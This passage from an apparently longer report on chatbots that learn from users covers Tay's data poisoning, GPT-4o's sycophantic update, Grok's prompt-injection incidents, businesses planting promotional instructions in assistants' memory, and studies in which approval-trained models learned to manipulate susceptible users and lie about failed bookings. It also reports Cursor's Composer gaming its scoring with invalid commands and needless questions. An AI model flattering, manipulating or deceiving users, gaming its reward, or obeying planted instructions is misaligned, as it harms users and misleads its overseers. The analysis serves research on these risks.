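The most direct evidence of Tay's influence on another chatbot comes from Meta. Its technical report for *BlenderBot 3* warns that when a chatbot learns from the public, some users may be adversarial, "as in the case of Microsoft's Tay". Ju and colleagues, who designed the methods for separating helpers from trolls, cited Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky's critique of Tay both when they described people who deliberately teach chatbots bad behaviour and when they explained why they expected trolls in real conversations. Tay was part of the reason Meta worked on filtering.

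Tay also became a standard example in computer security. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists it in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In MITRE's account, users reached Tay through Twitter, exploited the fact that it learned from their messages, skewed the training data with the "repeat after me" command, and so caused Tay to repeat hateful language to innocent users without prompting. MITRE treats the attack as data poisoning, as Microsoft does in its advice to cloud customers. *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter in an O'Reilly handbook for developers, calls Tay "one of the first examples of a language model-specific vulnerability". *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, part of an open textbook from eCampusOntario, teaches students the same account.

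MITRE is far more certain than the public evidence justifies, because nobody outside Microsoft has shown that the echo command changed Tay's stored language. But if developers believed that users had retrained Tay within a day, they had a reason to avoid live learning, whether or not they were right.

These sources don't show that developers concluded from the two cases that chatbots shouldn't learn live. Someone worried about another Tay could filter hostile messages, delay training to allow time for testing, or stop learning from the public. Meta's researchers mentioned Tay as a reason for filtering. In a note to their paper's title, they said they would train BlenderBot 3 in large batches, but they gave no reason and did not mention Tay there.

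Some developers who knew about Tay still wanted chatbots to learn from the public. Microsoft wrote in its apology for Tay that developers had to keep refining AI with large numbers of people, "often in public forums", and its next chatbot, Zo, learned from conversations. In 2019, three years after Tay, Hancock and colleagues were still considering live updates for their self-feeding chatbot. If Tay had established a rule against live learning, they either hadn't heard of it or didn't think it applied to a research bot with paid users.

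### Whether BlenderBot 3 influenced anyone

There is far less evidence that BlenderBot 3 influenced later practice. Researchers, many of them at Meta, reused its conversations to study feedback, which shows that the data were useful but doesn't show that the bot changed how companies update their models. Neither BlenderBot 3 nor Tay appears in OpenAI's or Anthropic's explanations of how they use conversations, or in Meta's current one.

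BlenderBot 3 also came too late to have inspired the practice of batch retraining, which Meta had already chosen when it launched the bot. Its offensive replies were not evidence against live learning, because no website visitor had changed the model that produced them. The experiment may even have encouraged companies to train on conversations, since BlenderBot 3x improved after Meta filtered and labelled them, but it is hard to find a developer outside Meta who cites that result as a reason.

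### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers would have good reasons to release fixed versions even if every user were honest. One is that test results apply only to the version tested. Microsoft (2026) says that before Copilot's release, experts attacked both the underlying models and the finished application, looking for ways to produce harmful replies. When the product changes, the company updates its tests and measures the product's performance again, using test conversations that people and other models score.

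A chatbot that changed its weights every minute would go through 1,440 versions a day. Automated tests could check some of them, and the operator could restore an old version if the scores fell, as Google recommends for continuous training. But human testers could not keep up, so users would talk to many versions that nobody had examined.

This reason has some connection to Tay, since Miller and colleagues used Tay to illustrate the danger of software that keeps changing after release. But they had been making that argument for years before Tay.

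### Forgetting, and the cost of an update

Neural networks also tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other digits, then to add two. As it learned the new sums, it quickly stopped giving the right answers to the old ones, because both skills depended on the same weights and the second round of training changed them without preserving the first skill.

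A live chatbot would face the same problem if it trained on whatever people were discussing. During a World Cup, thousands of messages about football could shift its weights toward football at the expense of, say, French grammar. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, and they can choose a better mixture if they collect all the new data first. They can also run their usual tests after training to see what the model has lost.

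The amount of computing required is another obstacle. When a chatbot reads a message, the computer passes the text through the model once. To learn from the message, it must also work backwards to find out how each weight should change, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it. The operator must then copy the new weights to every machine that answers users. For a model the size of BlenderBot 3, with 175 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 350 gigabytes per copy. Some methods update only a small part of a model, but SimSimi's approach took even less computing because its software only had to add a line of text to a database.

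This difference may explain why live learning seemed normal for SimSimi and Jabberwacky but strange for ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, developers largely moved from bots that retrieved stored sentences to large neural networks that wrote their own. Updating became expensive and hard to undo in the same years that Tay became famous, so it is easy to overestimate Tay's role in the decline of live learning.

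### Iruda and the private messages

The South Korean chatbot Iruda showed that training on conversations can harm the people who wrote them. Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, released it on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. The bot imitated a 20-year-old female student, and more than 750,000 people talked to it in about three weeks. Some users tried to draw it into sexual conversations. Others shared screenshots in which it insulted lesbians, disabled people and Black people. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021.

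People compared Iruda to Tay, but the more serious complaint was about where its words came from. Scatter Lab, which made Iruda, also ran relationship advice apps. People uploaded their private conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, and the apps estimated how the other person felt about them. Scatter Lab used these messages to build Iruda, and users noticed what looked like real people's names and addresses in its replies.

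South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, announced in April 2021 that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 people to develop Iruda's model, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The company had also stored about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, from which Iruda chose its replies. The apps' privacy policy had listed developing new services as a use of data, but the commission decided that people seeking advice about a boyfriend could not have expected their messages to end up in a chatbot. The boyfriends had not uploaded anything themselves. The commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000.

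Scatter Lab collected these messages before it launched Iruda, so the bot could expose them without live learning. Batch retraining gave the company time to remove private details, but the company did not use that time properly. Live learning would have made such a failure more likely, because someone's address could reach a stranger before anyone could review it.

Privacy explains some current policies better than trolling does. Companies generally give business customers' conversations the most protection, although employees using an office account are probably less likely to troll a chatbot than strangers with free accounts. If trolls were the main concern, training on the employees' conversations first would make more sense. But businesses have trade secrets and contracts to protect, and companies that sell to them have promised to keep their data out of training. Privacy law matters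 too. Microsoft did not train the older Copilot app on conversations from six countries, including South Korea. It said it would expand training gradually to comply with local privacy laws, and did not mention Iruda.

These policies govern which conversations a company may use, not how soon it may use them, and people who write about privacy have little reason to mention trolls. The policies are therefore weak evidence about why companies train in batches. But a company that has to honour opt-outs and deletions and remove personal details needs some time between receiving a message and training on it.

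### Paid labellers between the public and the model

In March 2022, five months before Meta launched BlenderBot 3, OpenAI published a way to learn from what users wanted without letting them decide which answers were good. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, by Ouyang and colleagues, described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that followed instructions better. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the web, so it might respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. The researchers were trying to solve this problem, which was different from Tay's.

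OpenAI's customers supplied many of the requests, or prompts, by typing them into a test page called the Playground, where a notice warned that the company might train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and personal details, and used at most 200 prompts from each customer. The limit made the collection more varied and would have hindered anyone who tried to flood the data with their own prompts.

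OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors to do the judging. They wrote good answers to some of the prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of many other prompts. Ranking nine answers takes one person a few minutes and yields 36 comparisons, because the ranking compares every answer with every other.

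The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. For each pair of answers, its loss is:

loss = log(1 + exp(*r*(worse) − *r*(better)))

This has the same form as the Cringe loss, but it compares two whole answers instead of two words. If the reward model gives the better answer a score of 2 and the worse one a score of 1, the loss is about 0.31. If it swaps the scores, the loss is about 1.31, so training pushes the scores toward the contractors' ranking. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and the researchers adjusted its weights so that it would write answers with higher scores.

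The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. The last stage of training also made the model worse at some other tasks, such as translation and reading comprehension, even though the data was carefully prepared. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this forgetting, but did not eliminate it, by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text.

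A troll could still have influenced InstructGPT a little by sending it vile requests, but a contractor would have decided what a good answer looked like. On the BlenderBot 3 website, visitors supplied both the messages and the ratings, and Meta had to pay crowdworkers afterwards to find out which ratings it could trust.

The method replaces the public's preferences with those of a small group. The contractors mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed on which of two answers was better only about 73% of the time. The method also takes longer, because contractors need days or weeks to write and rank thousands of answers. A company that depends on them will therefore train in batches whether or not it knows about Tay. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and other companies soon adopted versions of it.

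## Have users led later chatbots astray?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on paid contractors' judgments of which answers were good, but it later used feedback from ChatGPT's users as well. In April 2025 it released a version trained partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. That July, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X, as Tay had when the site was called Twitter. In early 2026, Microsoft reported that dozens of businesses had tried to plant promotional messages in the persistent memory of people's AI assistants. As far as these companies have disclosed, no user's message changed a model's weights in real time in any of these cases, but other people's input still affected the answers users got.

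### An update that flattered people

OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version told people what they wanted to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without giving better answers.

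OpenAI trained the update much as it had trained InstructGPT. The score for each reply combined several signals, such as whether the answer was correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs.

Adding a signal like this can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. These figures are only an illustration, since OpenAI has not published its own, but the company believed something similar had happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

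In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who is thinking of quitting a job may enjoy hearing that it's a brilliant idea and click the thumbs-up. If they quit and regret it a month later, the rating won't reflect that.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required before release measured it. The company went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

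The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval should be rated well.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer adds to every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

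OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and other results looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, invite some users to try updates early, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It still considered users' ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it did not promise to stop training on them.

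Like Microsoft with Tay, OpenAI withdrew a chatbot after public input apparently made it worse. But nobody has suggested that trolls were responsible this time. Most people who clicked the thumbs-up presumably liked the reply, so removing hostile users from the data would not have helped. OpenAI also had time to test the update, but released it despite some testers' doubts.

### How much of the flattery came from ratings?

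OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post describes a version of the update trained without the new ratings signal, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

Researchers also disagree about whether sycophancy comes from human feedback in general. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found it in models trained only to predict text, and another that did not find it in such models from OpenAI. The paper also cites a third study, in which 11 models protected users' feelings far more than people did, and in 48% of cases supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user had taken. That study also found that datasets of human preferences rewarded such behaviour. A chatbot might therefore learn to flatter users even if its developer ignored thumbs-ups altogether.

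Meta had a milder problem with its chatbot characters on Instagram and its other apps. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the characters' use of emojis rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 was among the most successful at getting people to chat more, but the researchers thought so many emojis made the characters seem inauthentic. They changed the training data and their instructions to annotators, and emoji use fell. Over all 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Meta counted this as an improvement, and it may well have been, but this measure counts both kindness and flattery as positive.

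### Learning to target a minority

Five months before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on users' approval could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, had the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

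They chose four situations in which pleasing someone could conflict with helping them.

| Situation | What users approved of | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking system fails | Not hearing about the failure | Say that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
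| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A choice that felt good at first | Leave out the risks |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion weights.

Many real users would object if a chatbot encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the users who discussed personal problems into two groups. One group rewarded the chatbot for supporting their harmful wishes, and the other preferred good advice. The chatbot also received some background on each user, which might describe a user in the first group as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone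 else suitable advice. It did this even when the background didn't describe them as gullible. For a service with 500 million weekly users, 2% would be 10 million people.

A developer could easily miss this, because a test that averages over all users would mostly measure the good advice. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% of such users scored about the same as the original. OpenAI's flattering update was much easier to notice because so many people encountered the same behaviour.

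Williams and colleagues tried two defences. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up to 75% of the data. It improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking experiment it produced subtler manipulation. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to recognise this as harmful.

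The researchers also looked at the reasoning the model wrote before its replies, where it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They warned that such text may not show how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

Paid annotators can make mistakes too, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation before rating a reply, which lets the model learn which tricks work on which kinds of people.

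No real people took part in the experiments, and Williams and colleagues admitted that the feedback was unrealistic in the setting where users decided whether to try something harmful. Their training also relied far more on user approval than OpenAI's did. The results show what such training can produce, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

### Testing more models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the four situations with 11 models of 500 million to 14 billion weights. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful or one-sided replies. In one example, a 23-year-old who hoped for a modelling career asked about smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot replied, "I think you'd be a fool not to try". The same chatbot gave a worried new parent sensible advice about smoking.

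The researchers had another language model score how harmful or one-sided each reply was, from 1 to 10. They then measured how differently a chatbot treated the two kinds of user:

gap = average score with susceptible users − average score with other users

If a chatbot's replies averaged 7 with susceptible users and 2 with everyone else, the gap would be 5. A chatbot that gave everyone equally bad advice would have a gap of 0, so the gap measures targeting of susceptible users rather than harm in general.

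Larger models were safer when they discussed personal problems. The correlation between a model's size and its largest gap during training was −0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1. But larger models targeted susceptible users more in the other two situations, advice on harmful choices (0.81) and politics (0.72).

Further experiments suggested two reasons for the difference. First, the chatbots were instructed to act as therapists when they discussed personal problems, which seems to have made the larger ones more careful. Giving them the same role when they advised on harmful choices was enough to remove the link between size and targeting. Second, in the original version of the harmful-choices setting, the chatbots had to recognise susceptible users from how they wrote, for example by noticing that someone wanted reassurance. Larger models were apparently better at this and used the ability to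 please people.

Safety training offered some protection. Two models without it showed large gaps when they discussed personal problems, while chat models of the same size showed small gaps or none. But it was hard to predict which models would go wrong. Three models from one family started with no gap, but the largest later became worse than the other two. Of seven standard safety tests, only the sycophancy test was much use as a warning, and only in some situations.

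Eshuijs and colleagues used a different training method, which may explain why some of their models did better. By their account, Williams and colleagues chose the 10 best- and 10 worst-rated of 160 conversations in each round, so a rare harmful reply could have a large influence if a user rated it highly. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five replies to the same message and compared only those, so it could learn a harmful reply only if it already wrote such replies fairly often. Like Williams and colleagues, they relied on simulated users, and the simulated ratings often disagreed with those of a second language model.

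### Grok and the posts it read

Grok answers questions on X, and its replies are public, as Tay's were. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July 2025, a few days after xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted an update that would "significantly" improve it. xAI began removing the posts after complaints, as Burke reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (2025). It froze Grok's public account that evening, but people could still talk to the bot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

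xAI apologised later that week. Its statement, which appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed an update to software "upstream of the @grok bot". This presumably meant the software that prepared the bot's context. The company said that the fault was separate from the language model itself and that the update had been active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay lasted. Old code in it had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI also said that the bot had received unintended instructions, one of which told it not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

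If this is right, Grok went wrong because of its context. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, a bot that reads posts on a social network has strangers' words in its context, and it can use the same post in its answers to many people. Someone could therefore influence Grok without talking to it, or even knowing it would read their posts. xAI could end the effect by changing the software, without retraining the model.

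Musk's explanation put more of the blame on users. He said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. The historian Angus Johnston rejected both accounts. He pointed out that in one of the most widely shared exchanges, Grok had made the first antisemitic remark and persisted when users objected.

There are other reasons to think xAI's explanation was incomplete. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), the company thanked X's users for helping it to "quickly identify and update the model". A few days later, it said the model was not at fault. According to Maginative, Musk complained on 13 July that the internet contained a great deal of left-wing text, much less right-wing text and little in between. He may have been talking about Grok's politics in general, but the remark suggests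 he thought the model's training text mattered too.

Extremist posts in the context also don't fully explain why Grok joined in, since a chatbot can read a post praising Hitler and condemn it. The instruction about political correctness, for which xAI and not its users was responsible, may have led Grok to join in. The model may also have learned to imitate such posts from its original training text. Separating these causes would require giving the same model the same posts with and without the instruction, and xAI has not published such a test.

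xAI disclosed more about Grok than Microsoft did about Tay, because it at least said which part of the system had failed and for how long. But its account is just as hard for outsiders to check. In both cases, people saw a chatbot praise Hitler and had to rely on the company to tell them where the words came from.

### Repeating what users wrote, again

In August 2026, Grok had a problem much closer to Tay's echo command. Users found they could get it to repeat text from their X profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026). It posted a call for Musk's assassination and a baseless accusation against him in capital letters.

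InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) reported that Grok, when asked to explain, blamed a "prompt injection", which is text that somebody puts where a model will read it in order to change what the model does. The description fits, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence, because it may be repeating what people have written about the incident.

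As with many of Tay's worst tweets, users had supplied the words, and there is no evidence that Grok learned anything from them. The text dictated to Tay was usually in the message just above the tweet, but the text given to Grok was in a profile, which the user could change afterwards. Even a complete screenshot of the conversation might therefore not show where the words had come from.

### Promotion in persistent memory

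Text from outsiders can affect an assistant for longer if the assistant saves it. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found businesses trying to exploit this through the buttons many websites now have for summarising a page with an AI assistant. Some of these buttons contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future conversations.

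Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 companies, mainly by examining links in emails. The companies were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and they worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. One sold security products. Several used the method to promote advice on health or money, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm. Others tried to save whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Ready-made tools made the method easy to use, and their makers advertised them as a way to get AI assistants to mention a website more often.

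Microsoft counted attempts but did not say how many succeeded or how many people received a biased recommendation as a result. The effect varied between assistants and changed over time. In several cases, behaviour that people had reported in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred when the researchers tested for it. However, the search relied mainly on emails, so it would have missed many buttons that people encountered only on websites.

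This is closer than the other cases to what many people believe happened to Tay, because the assistant stores an outsider's words and uses them later. MITRE's catalogue of attacks includes Tay and now lists memory poisoning as a separate technique. But each note affects only one account, so a company that wanted to influence a thousand people would need all of them to click.

The person affected may also find the problem harder to notice. Anyone could see that something was wrong with Tay, whereas a recommendation for a particular accounting program looks ordinary. Microsoft advises people to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but someone who clicked a button weeks earlier has little reason to check.

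Microsoft also warned that the influence could spread beyond the company that planted the note. If an assistant treats a website as trustworthy, it may also trust the comments strangers leave there.

Notes can mislead an assistant even when nobody plants them. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was common. Williams and colleagues suggested that a chatbot with a memory could learn from one user's feedback to behave harmfully only with that user, possibly without the user intending it. A company's overall test results would probably not reveal a problem that appeared in a single account.

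The table compares how long each kind of influence lasted and how many people it could reach.

| Route | Who supplied the input | How long it lasted | Whom it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (ChatGPT, April 2025) | Users who rated replies, mostly sincerely | About five days | Everyone who used the updated model |
| Context (Grok, July 2025) | People who posted on X, along with xAI's own instructions | 16 hours, according to xAI | People who asked Grok questions on X, and anyone who read the replies |
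| Persistent memory (AI assistants, 2026) | Businesses promoting themselves | Until somebody removes the note | The person who clicked the button |

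## Are developers returning to learning from live users?

As of December 2026, some developers retrain on their users' behaviour far more often than Meta did with BlenderBot 3. The clearest example is Composer, a model that writes and edits code for customers of the software company Cursor. Cursor says it can release an improved version as often as every five hours, but it still collects a batch of data and tests each version before release. Researchers have updated small models even more often, after every few exchanges, but mostly with simulated users that gave honest feedback meant to improve the model.

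### A new version every five hours

Cursor makes a program for writing code with help from AI. A user describes a change, and Cursor's Composer model reads files, runs commands and edits the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains the model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cursor first used this method on Tab, its feature that completes code as a person types.

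RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that also learns from whether users accept its code completions. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if they make some other edit or 10 seconds pass. The system uses these results directly as scores, so it needs no reward model.

Such scores can also teach a model when to stay silent. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 1 point, a rejected one loses half a point, and silence earns nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user will accept, a suggestion earns *p* − 0.5 × (1 − *p*) points on average. This is above zero only when *p* is more than a third, so the model scores best by staying silent unless a suggestion has more than a one-in-three chance of being accepted.

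But acceptance is an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub originally trained its coding assistant, Copilot, to get as many of its suggestions accepted as possible. *The road to better completions* says GitHub realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company began to also count how much of the accepted text people kept, and a later model increased that amount by 20%. GitHub has also used reinforcement learning to improve Copilot's suggestions for the next edit, releasing several major updates.

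Composer makes larger changes than a completion tool, so Cursor looks at what happens to Composer's edits and how users respond. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from people using the current version. It converts their behaviour into scores, calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and runs the new version through automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours.

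Jackson and colleagues want a short cycle so that the data comes from the version they are training, or one very close to it. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. But they found the signal so noisy that they needed large batches to make progress. Updating Composer after each message would therefore make little sense even if all its users were honest.

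Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in live use. Edits from the improved model stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the original rates or the number of users. The first two measures also resemble the signals used in training, so they are stronger evidence of happier users than of better code.

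At its fastest, this process produces almost five versions a day, too many for the kind of testing in which experts noticed something odd about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

Cursor's users now contribute to another company's model too. In July 2026, Cursor and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which Cursor says they trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI had agreed to buy Cursor. It is unclear whether Cursor still updates Composer every five hours.

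### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer twice learned to exploit the way Cursor scored it. The first case involved tool calls, the commands a model writes to read a file or run a program. Cursor threw out training examples with invalid commands, so they earned no score. Composer learned to write an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task, which spared it a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

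The second case was harder to notice because the behaviour looked sensible. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success would earn −0.2 points on average, so asking a question would score higher. Programmers want questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the scoring stopped Composer from asking more and more of them. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the scoring.

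Jackson and colleagues argue that a model is more likely to learn such tricks from a live product, because it could exploit any part of the system, but that the tricks are also easier to catch there. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users want their work done and will object. That seems right for a coding assistant that stops editing code, but less so for flattery, which many users enjoy.

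Neither case involved a troll. In both, Cursor's scoring rules rewarded something that nobody wanted, and its staff had to find out why.

### Learning from the next message

Most conversations don't produce a signal as clear as an accepted line of code, so researchers have tried using the user's next message as feedback. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the model itself to work out what that message implies about its previous reply.

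In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The software then shows the model the original question together with this complaint, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of its first answer. For each word, the training signal is:

signal = log(probability after seeing the follow-up / probability before)

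Suppose the model gave "water" a probability of 0.4 before seeing the complaint and 0.02 after. The signal is log(0.02/0.4), or about −3, so training makes the model less likely to write that word in the same situation. If the user had changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the two probabilities would be about the same and the signal would be close to zero.

The researchers tested this on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ordinary users and ChatGPT. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained signs of feedback, and a separate copy on 14,000 picked at random.

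| Test | Before training | Chosen conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small, particularly with random conversations, but unfiltered public data did not ruin the model. Some WildChat users were probably hostile, though the experiment didn't separate them from the rest or test whether they had taught the model anything harmful. It also used stored conversations, so this was batch retraining.

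Kleine Buening and colleagues tried live updates with simulated users. One user wanted short, casual summaries that a beginner could understand. After 50 interactions, a judge model rated the updated model's summaries above the original's more than 85% of the time. After 200 interactions, that figure was more than 95%. In another test, the user's preference switched to its opposite after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned.

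This flexibility is useful if a person changes their mind, but in a model that many people share, it could let a persistent troll just as quickly undo what others taught the model. The researchers warn that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals".

They also found some evidence that a live model would not forget what it learned earlier. Over 1,500 interactions, a model learned three preferences in turn and kept the earlier ones. But the three preferences were compatible, which made this a much easier test than months of conversation with the public.

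### How much the users add

If a model improves after training on conversations, the users' feedback may not be the reason. In the Meta study that showed the value of filtering rewritten replies, Jin and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on replies rewritten to address users' complaints. They trained another copy on new replies written without access to the complaints.

A judge model then compared each version's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, considering what each user seemed to like. The untrained model won 32.5% of the time. Training on new replies raised this to 46.3%, and training on replies that addressed the users' complaints raised it to 52.0%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on what users had said. On AlpacaEval, a test that doesn't involve particular users, the three versions scored 20.9%, 34.7% and 35.2%, so addressing the complaints added almost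 nothing.

In a second method, Jin and colleagues summarised each user's tastes from past conversations. For each request, the model wrote 64 replies, and a reward model chose the best and worst for that user. Using the summaries raised the model's win rate on personalisation from 52.7% to 61.0%, but its AlpacaEval score rose only from 77.0% to 77.9%. These results suggest that users' conversations are most useful for learning what particular people want, which a developer could also do with persistent memory.

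Ten people also compared the trained models with the original and preferred the trained ones about 73% of the time. For the training data, Meta kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from Llama, so the users had never seen the replies that the model learned to improve on. The main experiments also included no group of deliberately hostile users, although Jin and colleagues list jailbreak attempts, in which people try to get around a chatbot's safety rules, among the messages that need careful handling.

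Liu and colleagues found some of these people in real conversations. Messages were slightly more toxic than average when the user went on to praise the chatbot's answer. In the examples the researchers read, people often praised a chatbot for not refusing an improper request, and some did so to encourage more harmful answers. A system that treated all praise as a sign of quality would learn to comply with such requests.

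Honest feedback also caused problems. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on answers rewritten to address WildChat users' complaints, and another on new answers to randomly chosen requests. On a test of long, complex questions, the first scored 31.8 and the second 56.2. The researchers suggested that learning to guess what users want but haven't said might make a model worse at following clear instructions.

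Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who blame automated judges for such results, also ran an experiment in which they knew the right answers. They had a model plant errors in good replies, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A small model repaired 77.9% of the errors when given a user's comment and 42.7% without one. A larger model repaired 95.6% with a comment and 86.3% without.

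Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked the larger model to judge pairs of repairs by the small model, where only one repair in each pair had fixed the error. The larger model chose correctly 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix without help, but 72.2% of the time on errors it had needed the user's comment to fix. A developer who relies on automated judges to approve frequent updates could therefore reject some real improvements, particularly on problems where users have information the model lacks.

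### Updating after every 16 examples

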